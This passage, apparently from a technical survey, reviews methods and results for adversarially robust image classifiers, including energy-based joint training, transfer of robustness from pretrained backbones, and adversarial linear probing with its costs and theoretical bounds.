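Maximising the first part is the same as minimising cross-entropy. To maximise the second, each update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images drawn from the model. JEM draws an image using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts from noise and repeatedly moves the image towards lower energy, adding a little random noise at each step.

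Because the sampling is only approximate, Grathwohl and colleagues kept it out of the classification term. Their model reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an explicit classification loss, but only 30.1% when they trained on log p(x|y) + log p(y) instead, as some earlier energy-based models did.

JEM lost little clean accuracy by modelling the images. It scored 92.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a wide ResNet trained only to classify. However, JEM also left out batch normalisation, which rescales features using the statistics of the current batch. Without it, the ordinary classifier scored 93.6%, so the joint objective accounts for only 0.7 points of the gap. On CIFAR-100, the same architecture scored 74.2% without the density objective and 72.2% with it. A classification-only second stage on clean images would probably have had little accuracy to recover.

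Robustness had much more room to improve. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that JEM's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 40.5% with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 75.73% for standard adversarial training. SADA-JEM, a later variant, generates far better images and has a higher clean accuracy of 95.5%, but its robust accuracy is lower than JEM's, at 31.93%.

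### Training the robust classifier first

Yin and colleagues developed Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), which brings attacks into both parts of JEM's objective. Each update uses PGD twice:

1. PGD alters a training image within the perturbation budget to raise the classification loss, and the network learns to classify the result correctly. This is ordinary adversarial training.
2. PGD starts from an unrelated photograph, picks a class at random, and takes up to T steps that raise the score for that class. These steps have no perturbation budget, so the photograph can turn into something quite different. The network learns to give the result a high energy and real training images a low one.

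The loss for the generative part is

L_gen = −average over real x of log σ(−E(x)) − average over made images x′ of log(1 − σ(−E(x′)))

where E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(s_k(x)) and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is essentially the discriminator's task in a GAN, except that the network makes the generated images itself.

This loss is more stable than JEM's, which keeps pushing down the energy of a real image with the same force however low it already is. In DAT, the push is proportional to 1 − σ(−E(x)), so it shrinks to 1% of full strength once σ(−E(x)) reaches 0.99. The drawback is that, at the theoretical optimum, every real image has the same energy, so the model learns which images are plausible but not how common they are.

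DAT reverses Rob-GAN's order. Its first stage is adversarial training with only the classification loss, and anyone who already has a robust classifier can skip it. The second stage keeps that loss and adds the generative one. Yin and colleagues chose this order partly because batch normalisation made the generative loss oscillate and fail to converge. They use batch normalisation in the first stage, where it speeds up training, and freeze its statistics in the second.

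By the paper's estimate, one second-stage update on CIFAR-10 takes 109 units of work per image with T = 40, compared with 23 for ordinary adversarial training. Because the second stage lasts 26 epochs instead of 300, it adds only about 41% to the total work.

The table shows the effect on accuracy. The attack is AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the two CIFAR datasets and 3.0 for ImageNet. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

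| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT, T = 40 | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT, T = 50 | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 72.16% | 47.78% | 23.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | DAT, T = 45 | 65.76% | 45.94% | 10.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | DAT, T = 50 | 60.12% | 42.55% | 9.53 |
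| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DAT, T = 15 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DAT, T = 30 | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 |

DAT is far more robust than JEM, but the adversarially trained classifier it starts from is just as robust. Their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 differs by 0.02 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.07 between training runs. With more generative steps, the images improve, but robust accuracy falls on all three datasets and clean accuracy falls more. On CIFAR-100 with T = 50, the second stage lowers clean accuracy by 12.0 points and robust accuracy by 5.2 points.

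These losses may be larger than they would be for a classifier, because Yin and colleagues kept the second-stage checkpoint with the best FID rather than one chosen for accuracy.

The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy narrowed from 3.4 to 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it widened from 9.2 points to 15.0 with T = 15 and to 24.6 with T = 30.

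### The ConvNeXt-L result

In one case, DAT appears to add a great deal of robustness. For ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, robust accuracy on ImageNet rises from 33.38% to 56.40% in the main comparison. But that comparison uses an ℓ2 attack, and the baseline had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. In an appendix, Yin and colleagues tested both norms and also ran a second stage with ℓ∞ attacks:

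| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training for ℓ∞ | 78.25% | 59.40% | 33.38% |
| DAT, second stage with ℓ∞ attacks | 76.58% | 57.94% | 33.40% |
| DAT, second stage with ℓ2 attacks | 75.73% | 51.90% | 56.40% |

When the second stage keeps the original norm, ℓ2 robustness doesn't change and ℓ∞ robustness falls slightly. The 23-point rise therefore comes from changing the attack, not from the generative loss. A ConvNeXt-L adversarially trained for ℓ2 without the generative loss would be a fair baseline.

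The result is still informative about second stages in general. After a first stage of 100 epochs, a second stage of about one pass through ImageNet gave the network substantial protection against a different kind of attack. It also lowered ℓ∞ robustness by 7.5 points and clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

### How far the two objectives conflict

Yin and colleagues tested the conflict more directly by varying the weights of the two losses on CIFAR-10. With equal weights, clean accuracy was 91.88% and robust accuracy was 75.73%. Weights of 1.4 for classification and 0.6 for generation raised these to 92.52% and 75.97%, and the reverse weights lowered them to 91.16% and 75.11%. Image quality moved in the opposite direction, with FID worsening from 9.09 at equal weights to 10.02 when classification had more weight and improving to 8.77 when generation did. The mixed-loss argument predicts this pattern,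 though the effects are small.

The generative loss does not always reduce accuracy. Robust classifiers are usually trained on heavily altered copies of images, for example with shifted colours and blanked-out patches. When both losses used such copies, clean accuracy was 92.68% and robust accuracy 75.93%, slightly above the adversarially trained baseline's 92.34% and 75.73%. Using more natural-looking images for the generative loss improved FID from 15.35 to 9.07 but lowered clean accuracy to 91.86% and robust accuracy to 75.66%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the shared features adapt to the images used for the generative loss, and that features suited to realistic images can be worse for robustness. The slight gain with heavily altered images could also come from the additional training epochs.

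Adversarial classification helps the generative objective. When Yin and colleagues ran the second stage on ImageNet with clean images in the classification loss, the gradients of the class scores with respect to the pixels grew by orders of magnitude, but they stayed bounded when the loss used adversarial images. Training against attacks limits how sharply the scores can change near a real image, and the generative steps follow those gradients. Liu and Hsieh make a similar argument about steep discriminators.

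Unlike Rob-GAN, DAT has no final stage that trains with only the classification loss, so the two are not directly comparable. The experiment with loss weights suggests that adding such a stage would recover some clean accuracy. But it might also return the network to its state after the first stage, in which case the generative training would not benefit anyone who only wants a classifier.

EB-JDAT, another energy-based method presented at CVPR 2026, trains everything jointly instead of in stages. The reasons for using separate stages are mostly practical. Researchers can reuse an existing robust classifier and avoid the instability that batch normalisation can cause. Neither reason always applies. ConvNeXt uses layer normalisation, which Yin and colleagues left unchanged in both stages, and Grathwohl and colleagues later trained joint models with batch normalisation without trouble. Separate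 stages also help research because the first-stage classifier is a natural baseline for measuring what the second stage adds. Joint training requires a separate run without the generative loss to get that baseline.

### Generated images after Rob-GAN

Later work has gone much further with Rob-GAN's other idea, training the classifier on generated images. Liu and Hsieh used generated images because adversarial training mainly protects the neighbourhoods of the training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a test image may lie far from all of them. A generator can supply as many more as training needs. In their experiments, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was smaller when training included generated images.

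A generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs adds no new observations. It can help only by filling the space between those photographs with realistic, correctly labeled images, so its quality limits the benefit. This may be why Liu and Hsieh gave generated images a lower weight.

Diffusion models have since taken over the generator's role. They usually make the images before adversarial training begins, so the classifier doesn't also have to act as a discriminator. Some robust models now train on 20 to 100 million generated images. For CIFAR-10, 100 million would be 2,000 times the number of real training images.

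Such classifiers are much more robust than early adversarially trained ones. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ model in Chen and colleagues' comparison, trained on diffusion-generated images, scored 70.90%, while the network from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%. The generated images account for only part of this 27-point gain, because the networks and training methods also differ.

A diffusion model can also contribute its features. Huang and colleagues used them in a feature-matching loss that raised both clean and robust accuracy. Unlike the discriminator in Rob-GAN or the single network in DAT, their classifier does not have to tell real images from generated ones or generate images. The diffusion model is needed only during training, so predictions take no more compute than those of an ordinary classifier.

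## Choosing the pretrained model: how much robustness transfers

With an ordinary pretrained backbone, nearly all the robustness has to come from adversarial fine-tuning. A robustly pretrained backbone already resists some attacks, so fine-tuning mainly has to adapt it to the new classes without undoing that resistance. However, robust backbones are scarce and usually less accurate on their original task.

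Arguments for robust backbones often run together three claims, which researchers made at different times and tested in different ways:

- Adversarial fine-tuning reaches a higher robust accuracy when it starts from a robust backbone.
- A robust backbone gives some robust accuracy on a new task even if the second stage uses only clean images.
- A robust backbone gives higher clean accuracy on a new task.

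### A better start for adversarial fine-tuning

The first claim comes from Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They adversarially trained a wide ResNet on ImageNet images shrunk to 32×32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for only five epochs. The attack in the table is twenty-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

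| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Robust pretraining, then adversarial fine-tuning of all weights | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Robust pretraining, then adversarial training of the last layer | not given | 46.6% | not given | 26.1% |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 and 9.2 points, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Training only the last layer was enough to match a network adversarially trained from scratch. Under a much stronger attack, with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images, still 7.1 points above the baseline's score under the weaker attack.

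Pretraining also added over a million labelled images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. Hendrycks and colleagues report that pretraining without adversarial examples did not produce substantial robustness, but they provide no figures. When they removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by only about one point, so the gain did not depend on overlapping classes.

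Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, avoided the problem of extra data by pretraining and fine-tuning on the same CIFAR-10 images. Their pretraining was self-supervised, meaning it used no human labels. The network was trained on adversarially perturbed images to predict an image's rotation, put shuffled pieces back in order, or choose the right patch to fill a hole. Pretraining on the best of these three tasks raised robust accuracy by 3.83 points and clean accuracy by 1.3 points over adversarial training from scratch.

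They also combined three kinds of pretraining (none, ordinary and adversarial) with clean or adversarial fine-tuning of the head or the whole network. Most of the robustness came from adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarial pretraining mainly made fine-tuning faster, with the best robust accuracy reached after 46 to 50 epochs instead of 99. This saves computation for someone who downloads the backbone, but much less for someone who also has to do the pretraining. The gain in robustness was smaller than the 11.6 points in the earlier experiment, which suggests that extra data accounted for a good part of that earlier gain, although the networks and pretraining tasks differed too.

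### Robustness from a clean second stage

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tested whether the second stage needs adversarial examples. They took adversarially trained CIFAR networks, reset the last few of the 17 blocks, and retrained those blocks on clean images. Robust accuracy held up when they retrained only the blocks nearest the output but dropped suddenly as they included earlier ones, so most of the robustness was in the features rather than the head.

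They then froze the backbone and trained a new linear head on clean images from another dataset. Robust accuracy is again measured under twenty-step PGD, with the ℓ∞ budget given in pixel levels.

| Pretraining data | New task | Budget | Clean, ordinary backbone | Clean, robust backbone | Robust, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 83.05% | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The other half | 8 | 71.44% | 58.48% | 15.86% |
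| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 90.49% | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5 | 72.84% | 68.88% | 15.21% |

With an ordinary backbone, robust accuracy was never above 0.05%. Robustness therefore transfers, but only partly. Networks adversarially trained on the new task with the same budget of 5 levels scored 53.11% on CIFAR-10 and 29.54% on CIFAR-100, so the clean heads reached between two fifths and half of the robust accuracy from direct adversarial training. Transfer also depends on how similar the tasks are. A head for the same 50 CIFAR-100 classes that the backbone had trained on reached 25.16%, compared with 15.86% for the other 50.

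The robustness disappears if clean training updates the whole network freely. Shafahi and colleagues limited the damage by adding a penalty to the classification loss:

L = ℓ( g(f(x)), y ) + λ ‖ f(x) − f₀(x) ‖₂

where f₀ is the original robust backbone. The penalty keeps the new features close to the old ones. When they moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with almost no penalty (λ = 10⁻⁷), clean accuracy was 89.07% and robust accuracy 0.61%. With λ = 0.005, the figures were 79.35% and 17.61%. That is about 7 points more clean accuracy than the frozen backbone gave, at practically the same robust accuracy.

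Training the second stage on clean images seems to work best when labels are scarce. On subsets of CIFAR-100 with very few images per class, a head trained on clean images on top of a robust ImageNet backbone had higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust, but it took about three times as much compute, even with a three-step attack.

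An ordinary backbone has much less robustness to preserve, but clean fine-tuning reduces that too. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) took a vision transformer with ordinary pretraining, fine-tuned it on clean images in seven ways, and tracked its accuracy. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, robust accuracy rose to about 25% at around step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy rose to about 90%. The early rise is expected, since a new head has to learn the classes before it can classify anything under attack. Li and colleagues attribute the later fall to the network learning features that predict the class well but change easily under attack.

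The decline was gentler on CIFAR-10, whose classes overlap with the pretraining data, than on a dataset of 200 bird species. Updating only the head, or updating every weight, gave a worse balance of clean and robust accuracy than the best methods that update a small share of the weights inside the network. Stopping early could preserve some robustness, but these tests used an attack budget of just 1/255. At the budgets of 5/255 and 8/255 in the previous table, an ordinary backbone with a clean head had essentially no robustness to preserve.

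### Clean accuracy on a new task

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) made the third claim in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* It is the most surprising claim because robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet itself. They compared ordinary and robust ImageNet backbones on 12 datasets, using only clean images to train on each new task. For each dataset, they chose the best of several architectures and, for the robust backbones, the best ℓ2 pretraining budget.

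With a linear head on frozen features, the robust backbone had higher clean accuracy on all 12 datasets, by 5.2 points on average. The gain was 21.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 14.2 on CIFAR-10, but less than 0.3 on three other datasets. Fine-tuning the whole network cut the average gain to 0.75 points, with individual results between −0.2 and +3.0. A robust backbone therefore adds little clean accuracy when every weight is updated.

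The best pretraining budget was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues think the best budget depends on how fine the relevant detail is. They had to enlarge CIFAR images to ImageNet size, which turns each pixel into a block of pixels and puts more distance between the classes, so a backbone that ignores small changes can still tell the images apart. When they shrank the other datasets' images to 32×32 pixels and enlarged them again, the best budgets became similar to CIFAR's. A strongly robust backbone may therefore be a bad choice for telling similar aircraft or birds apart.

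The largest gains are also hard to trust because the baseline may have been weak. The best ordinary backbone in this comparison reached 81.29% on CIFAR-10 and 60.08% on CIFAR-100 with a linear head, while Shafahi and colleagues got 90.49% and 72.84% from an ordinary ResNet-50. Their ordinary backbone was more accurate than their robust one, though they tried only one strength of robust pretraining on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues did not measure robust accuracy on the new tasks, so their results are not evidence for or against the other two claims.

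### A comparison of 40 backbones

These early studies mostly used ResNets. Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, compared 40 backbones of 5 to 90 million parameters, five of them robust. The backbones included convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids of the two, pretrained on labeled images, images alone or images with captions. The study tested three adversarial second stages on each backbone: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for five epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs.

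They also tried two losses. One was the usual cross-entropy on adversarial examples. The other was TRADES, which adds a penalty to the clean loss when the predictions for the clean image x and the attacked image x′ differ:

L = cross-entropy( p(x), y ) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Here p is the vector of class probabilities, KL is a standard measure of how much two such vectors differ, and β was 1. The 240 combinations gave 1,440 configurations over six small datasets. Training used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The tests covered clean images, AutoAttack in three norms, and common corruptions such as blur and noise, giving 7,200 accuracy measurements.

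Within each second stage, 80 combinations of backbone and loss were ranked on 30 tests (six datasets, each with five kinds of input). The main ranking used Borda scores, which add up a combination's rankings on the 30 tests. A second ranking used the sum of the 30 accuracies, which is 30 times the mean accuracy.

ConvNeXt-B ranked first after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, with a mean accuracy of 66.0%. It is a convolutional network with ordinary supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet. Two hybrid networks came next, and the best robust backbone was ninth. All of the top ten used TRADES. Robust backbones took the first eight places with adversarial linear probing and the first four with five epochs of full fine-tuning. Heuillet and colleagues conclude that robust pretraining is clearly best when resources are limited.

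The ranking is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. EfficientNet-B0, a small ordinary network, ranked tenth in linear probing with a mean accuracy of 1.8%. Its total over the 30 tests was 0.54, compared with 0.55 for random guessing. A head that gives the same answer to every image keeps its chance accuracy under attack, because the attacker can't change the answer, while a working head on an ordinary backbone can drop to zero. Since 18 of the 30 tests involve an attack, a classifier that does no better than chance can rank highly.

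Ranking by total accuracy puts only three robust entries in the top ten for linear probing. But this ranking has the opposite bias, since 12 of the tests involve no attacker and an ordinary backbone can do well on those alone. The short training runs are another problem. The flower dataset has 1,020 training images and the batch size is 1,042, so five epochs of "full fine-tuning" are only five updates.

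The comparison also mixes the effect of robust pretraining with that of the amount of pretraining data. All five robust backbones had trained only on the standard ImageNet (ImageNet-1k). The next table compares them with ordinary backbones of the same architecture and pretraining data, using the better loss for each. The figures are mean accuracies over the 30 tests.

| Architecture | Full fine-tuning, robust | Full fine-tuning, ordinary | Linear probing, robust | Linear probing, ordinary |
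|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.4% | 54.7% | 11.3% | 18.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 49.0% | 52.0% | 25.2% | 14.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 39.3% | 29.6% | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| DeiT-S | 44.0% | 28.0% | 30.4% | 9.9% |
| ViT-B | 30.9% | 41.7% | 5.8% | 14.5% |

Neither robust nor ordinary pretraining is consistently better on equal data. Robust pretraining helps ResNet-50 and the small transformer DeiT-S a great deal, even after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, but hurts the larger transformer ViT-B. Tuning may explain some of this difference, because every configuration had the same 140 minutes for choosing settings, which allows fewer trials for a large network. For ConvNeXt-B with full fine-tuning, robust pretraining adds less than one point, whereas moving the ordinary version from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-22k adds 11. The leading ordinary model probably owes its position to more pretraining data, but the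 comparison included no robust backbone trained on that much data.

Heuillet and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning with a different loss from the one used in robust pretraining, because the best result with a robust backbone used a different loss on five of the six datasets. But all the robust backbones were pretrained with cross-entropy on adversarial examples, so changing the loss always meant switching to TRADES, which did better overall anyway.

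### A proof that robustness can transfer

The experiments don't settle whether clean examples can give better than partial transfer. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves that they can in one simplified setting. The model adapts through in-context learning, which means it receives N labelled clean examples of a new task together with the image to classify. Its weights stay fixed, and it needs no new head.

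Each task has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and its inputs have the form

x = y U a

where a is a random vector from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The matrix U is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) that differs from task to task, while μ and Σ are the same for all tasks. The attacker may change only the input to be classified, within an ℓ2 budget smaller than the length of μ. The model is a transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. It also needs enough layers, at least as many as there are distinct levels of variance among the directions that carry information about the class.

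Pretraining minimises the worst-case loss over T tasks. Kumano proved that on any new task of this kind, the robust error then exceeds the lowest error possible for any classifier by at most an amount of order

1/√T + 1/N

so the gap vanishes as the numbers of pretraining tasks and examples grow. Ordinary pretraining leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited data, unless there is only one level of variance.

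The reason is easiest to see in the best possible classifier, which is linear with weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attacker's budget. For example, suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and a second, independent feature has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker, the weights are 1 and 10, because the second feature is small but very consistent. An ℓ2 budget of 0.51 corresponds to τ = 1, and the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1. The classifier then relies mostly on the first feature, which is too large for the attacker to cancel. Robust accuracy rises from about 1% to 69%, and clean accuracy falls from 92% to 85%.

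More data does not remove that loss of clean accuracy. In simulations with 1,000 examples per task, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 45.1% to 77.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.0%. Getting within a fixed distance of the best possible error takes only one example for clean inputs, but for attacked inputs the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the dimension.

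Practical networks differ greatly from this setting. Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with standard attention on pairs of image classes that pretraining had not included. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, which is close to the 50% that a constant answer scores on two equally common classes. The attacker in these tests altered a compressed summary of each image, not its pixels. The theorem shows that a clean second step need not lose robustness when the tasks share enough structure, but it can't be used to predict how much robustness a ResNet or a vision transformer will keep.

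### Which backbone to start from

The evidence supports the following rule of thumb, starting with the compute available for the second stage:

1. **Enough compute for tens of epochs of full adversarial fine-tuning.** Start with a modern backbone that has the largest relevant pretraining dataset, even if its pretraining was ordinary. Try a robust backbone as well if one exists, especially if the network has to be small. A short linear probe is a poor way to choose between the two, because it can favour a robust backbone whose advantage disappears with longer training.
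2. **Enough compute only for a head or a few epochs.** Use a robust backbone whose pretraining matched the norm and approximate budget of the expected attack. With a handful of labelled images per class, a head trained on clean images is a sensible first attempt. With more labels, add adversarial examples.
3. **A new task unlike the pretraining data.** Expect a frozen robust backbone to lose much of its advantage, and move compute from the head to the rest of the network. If the classes differ only in fine detail, prefer a backbone that trained with a smaller perturbation budget.
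4. **No suitable robust backbone.** Adversarially fine-tune an ordinary one in full. Robust pretraining from scratch makes sense mainly when many later tasks will share the cost. If that is also too expensive, a clean head on an ordinary backbone is useful only for clean images.

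## Training only the head on frozen features

Training only the head saves much less compute on adversarial images than on clean ones, so adversarial linear probing makes sense mainly when the frozen features are already hard for an attacker to move. Training the head changes how heavily it weights each feature, but not how far an attacker can move the features.

### The two procedures

Linear probing on clean images has three steps:

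1. Run every training image through the frozen backbone once and store the features. For CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, this gives 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers, or about 100 megabytes.
2. Train a linear layer on the stored features with the cross-entropy loss. Fan and colleagues used 25 epochs, batches of 512 images and a learning rate of 0.1, which they cut at epochs 15 and 20.
3. Attach the layer to the backbone and test the complete classifier, both on clean images and under attack.

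Batch normalisation has to use its saved statistics throughout, because otherwise an image's features would depend on the other images in its batch. Training on randomly cropped or mirrored copies also complicates storing features, because the copies change in every epoch. One can either store features for several copies of each image or run the backbone again in every epoch.

Adversarial linear probing repeats three different steps for every batch:

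1. Run PGD against the complete classifier. Each PGD step carries the gradient of the loss back through the head and the frozen backbone to the pixels.
2. Pass the finished adversarial images through the backbone to get their features.
3. Update the head to lower the loss on those features, and leave the backbone's weights alone.

Features can't be computed once and reused, because the attack keeps changing the inputs during training. The backbone's weights should stay out of the update, but gradients still have to flow through it to the input, because the attack uses them to compute its perturbations. It is easy to block these gradients by mistake when freezing the backbone.

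### What the attack costs

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, measured these computational requirements by training a robustly pretrained Swin transformer for 40 epochs on Caltech-256, using one graphics card.

| Weights that move | Clean images | Seven-step attack | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.71 hours | 11.98 hours | 2.33 hours |
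| Whole network | 2.26 hours | 13.50 hours | 3.86 hours |

Freezing the backbone cuts training time by 69% on clean images but by only 11% under the seven-step attack, because making the adversarial examples takes most of that time. The clean head could train even faster, since most of its 0.71 hours, or about a minute per epoch, probably went into rerunning the frozen backbone.

These timings also weaken a recommendation in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which proposes adversarial linear probing as a low-compute way to predict the results of full fine-tuning. Probing predicted those results better than a five-epoch run of full fine-tuning. But the probe and the full run both lasted 50 epochs and used a ten-step attack, so probing may save only about a tenth of the compute.

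Shortening the attack saves much more computation. The usual objection to one-step attacks is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the single step but loses nearly all its robustness to PGD. Zhao and Bagchi saw this when they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with a perturbation budget of 8/255. When they fine-tuned the whole Swin transformer, catastrophic overfitting began only at 12/255, and with a frozen backbone it did not occur even at 32/255. They suggest that training only the head is safer because it cannot change the features.

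At standard perturbation budgets, training a head with a one-step attack instead of a seven-step attack reduces its robustness only slightly. Averaged over five datasets, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 0.2 points lower at 4/255 and 1.5 points lower at 8/255. At 32/255 on Caltech-256, one-step training gave 5.0% and seven-step training gave 10.9%, because a single large step approximates the worst case poorly. All these heads used robust backbones, so the results may not hold for ordinary ones.

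### What a head can fix

Suppose the backbone turns an image into the features (0.5, 0.6), and the classifier is right whenever its score is positive. A head with weights (w₁, w₂) gives the score 0.5w₁ + 0.6w₂. If an attacker can move the two features independently by up to r₁ and r₂, the lowest possible score is

0.5w₁ + 0.6w₂ − r₁|w₁| − r₂|w₂|

The table compares three heads against two attackers. Both attackers can move the second feature by 1.0, but they differ in how far they can move the first.

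| Head | Clean score | Lowest score, first feature moves by 0.1 | Lowest score, first feature moves by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Training on clean images favours the head (1, 1), which has the highest clean score, 1.1, but the first attacker can reduce that score to 0. The head (1, 0) ignores the fragile second feature. Its clean score is only 0.5, but its score under attack is at least 0.4. Adversarial linear probing can find this head because weight on the second feature raises the loss under attack.

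No such solution exists against the second attacker, who can move the features to (0, 0) and a little past it in any direction. Every linear head through the origin scores 0 at (0, 0), so whatever its weights, it gives some of the points just past (0, 0) a negative score.

A more complicated head wouldn't help if the other class had an image with features (−0.5, −0.6). The second attacker could move both images to (0, 0), and no head can give the same features two different labels, so the backbone would have to change. In a real network, the same pixels affect all the features, so the attacker usually can't move them independently and may be weaker than in this example.

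For a linear head on frozen features, cross-entropy is a convex function of the weights. The worst-case loss over all perturbations is also convex, since it is a maximum of convex functions, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If an adversarially trained head has stopped improving and still has low robust accuracy on its training images, the features are the likely problem, and more epochs or a new random start probably won't help.

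### A bound based on the backbone's sensitivity

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a general limit on how much an attack can raise the loss. Their theorem covers any backbone f with a linear head W, however either was trained. It makes two further assumptions:

- For all scores the classifier can produce, the loss lies between 0 and C₂. It is also C₁-Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the scores alters the loss by at most C₁ times the size of that change, measured in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.
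- The n images used to measure sensitivity are independent draws from the data distribution, and the classifier is fixed before the draw.

Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

L_adv ≤ L_clean + C₁ · N(W) · S + C₂ · √( ln(2/ρ) / (2n) )

S = average over the n images of [ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ]

L_clean and L_adv are the expected losses on clean and attacked images. S is the backbone's sensitivity, the average distance the worst perturbation moves the features. Measuring S requires neither labels nor a head. The last term accounts for the error from measuring S on a finite sample.

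N(W) is the head's contribution. Each row of W holds the weights for one class. If the Lipschitz condition uses the ℓ∞ norm, N(W) is the length of the longest row. For the ℓ1 norm it is the sum of the row lengths, and for the ℓ2 norm it is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Cross-entropy satisfies the condition in the ℓ∞ norm with C₁ = 2.

The proof starts with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If an attack moves the features by a distance d, any class score changes by at most d times the length of that class's row. The Lipschitz condition then limits the change in the loss. Averaging over the images gives the middle term, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives the last one. On a fixed set of images, the last term and the upper limit C₂ are unnecessary.

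Nern and colleagues also proved a condition for single images. The predicted class y cannot change if, for every other class j, the attack moves the features by no more than

( score of y − score of j ) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

They tested both results with clean heads on two robust backbones, one pretrained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone but only 1/255 for the ImageNet one.

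| Backbone | New task | S | Measured rise in loss | Rise allowed by the bound | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 8.6 | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.80 | 19 | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.47 | 6.5 | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 60 | 16% | 0.1% |
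| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 9.4 | 213 | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.14 | 7.7 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The bound held every time, but it was about 12 to 55 times the measured rise in loss, which is too loose for a useful guarantee. In the first row it allows a rise of 8.6, while a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a total loss of 2.3.

The condition for single images is tighter, but in four of the six cases, most robust images still don't meet it. Every image that met it resisted the attack, but as measured here it isn't a strict certificate, because PGD may not find the perturbation that moves the features furthest.

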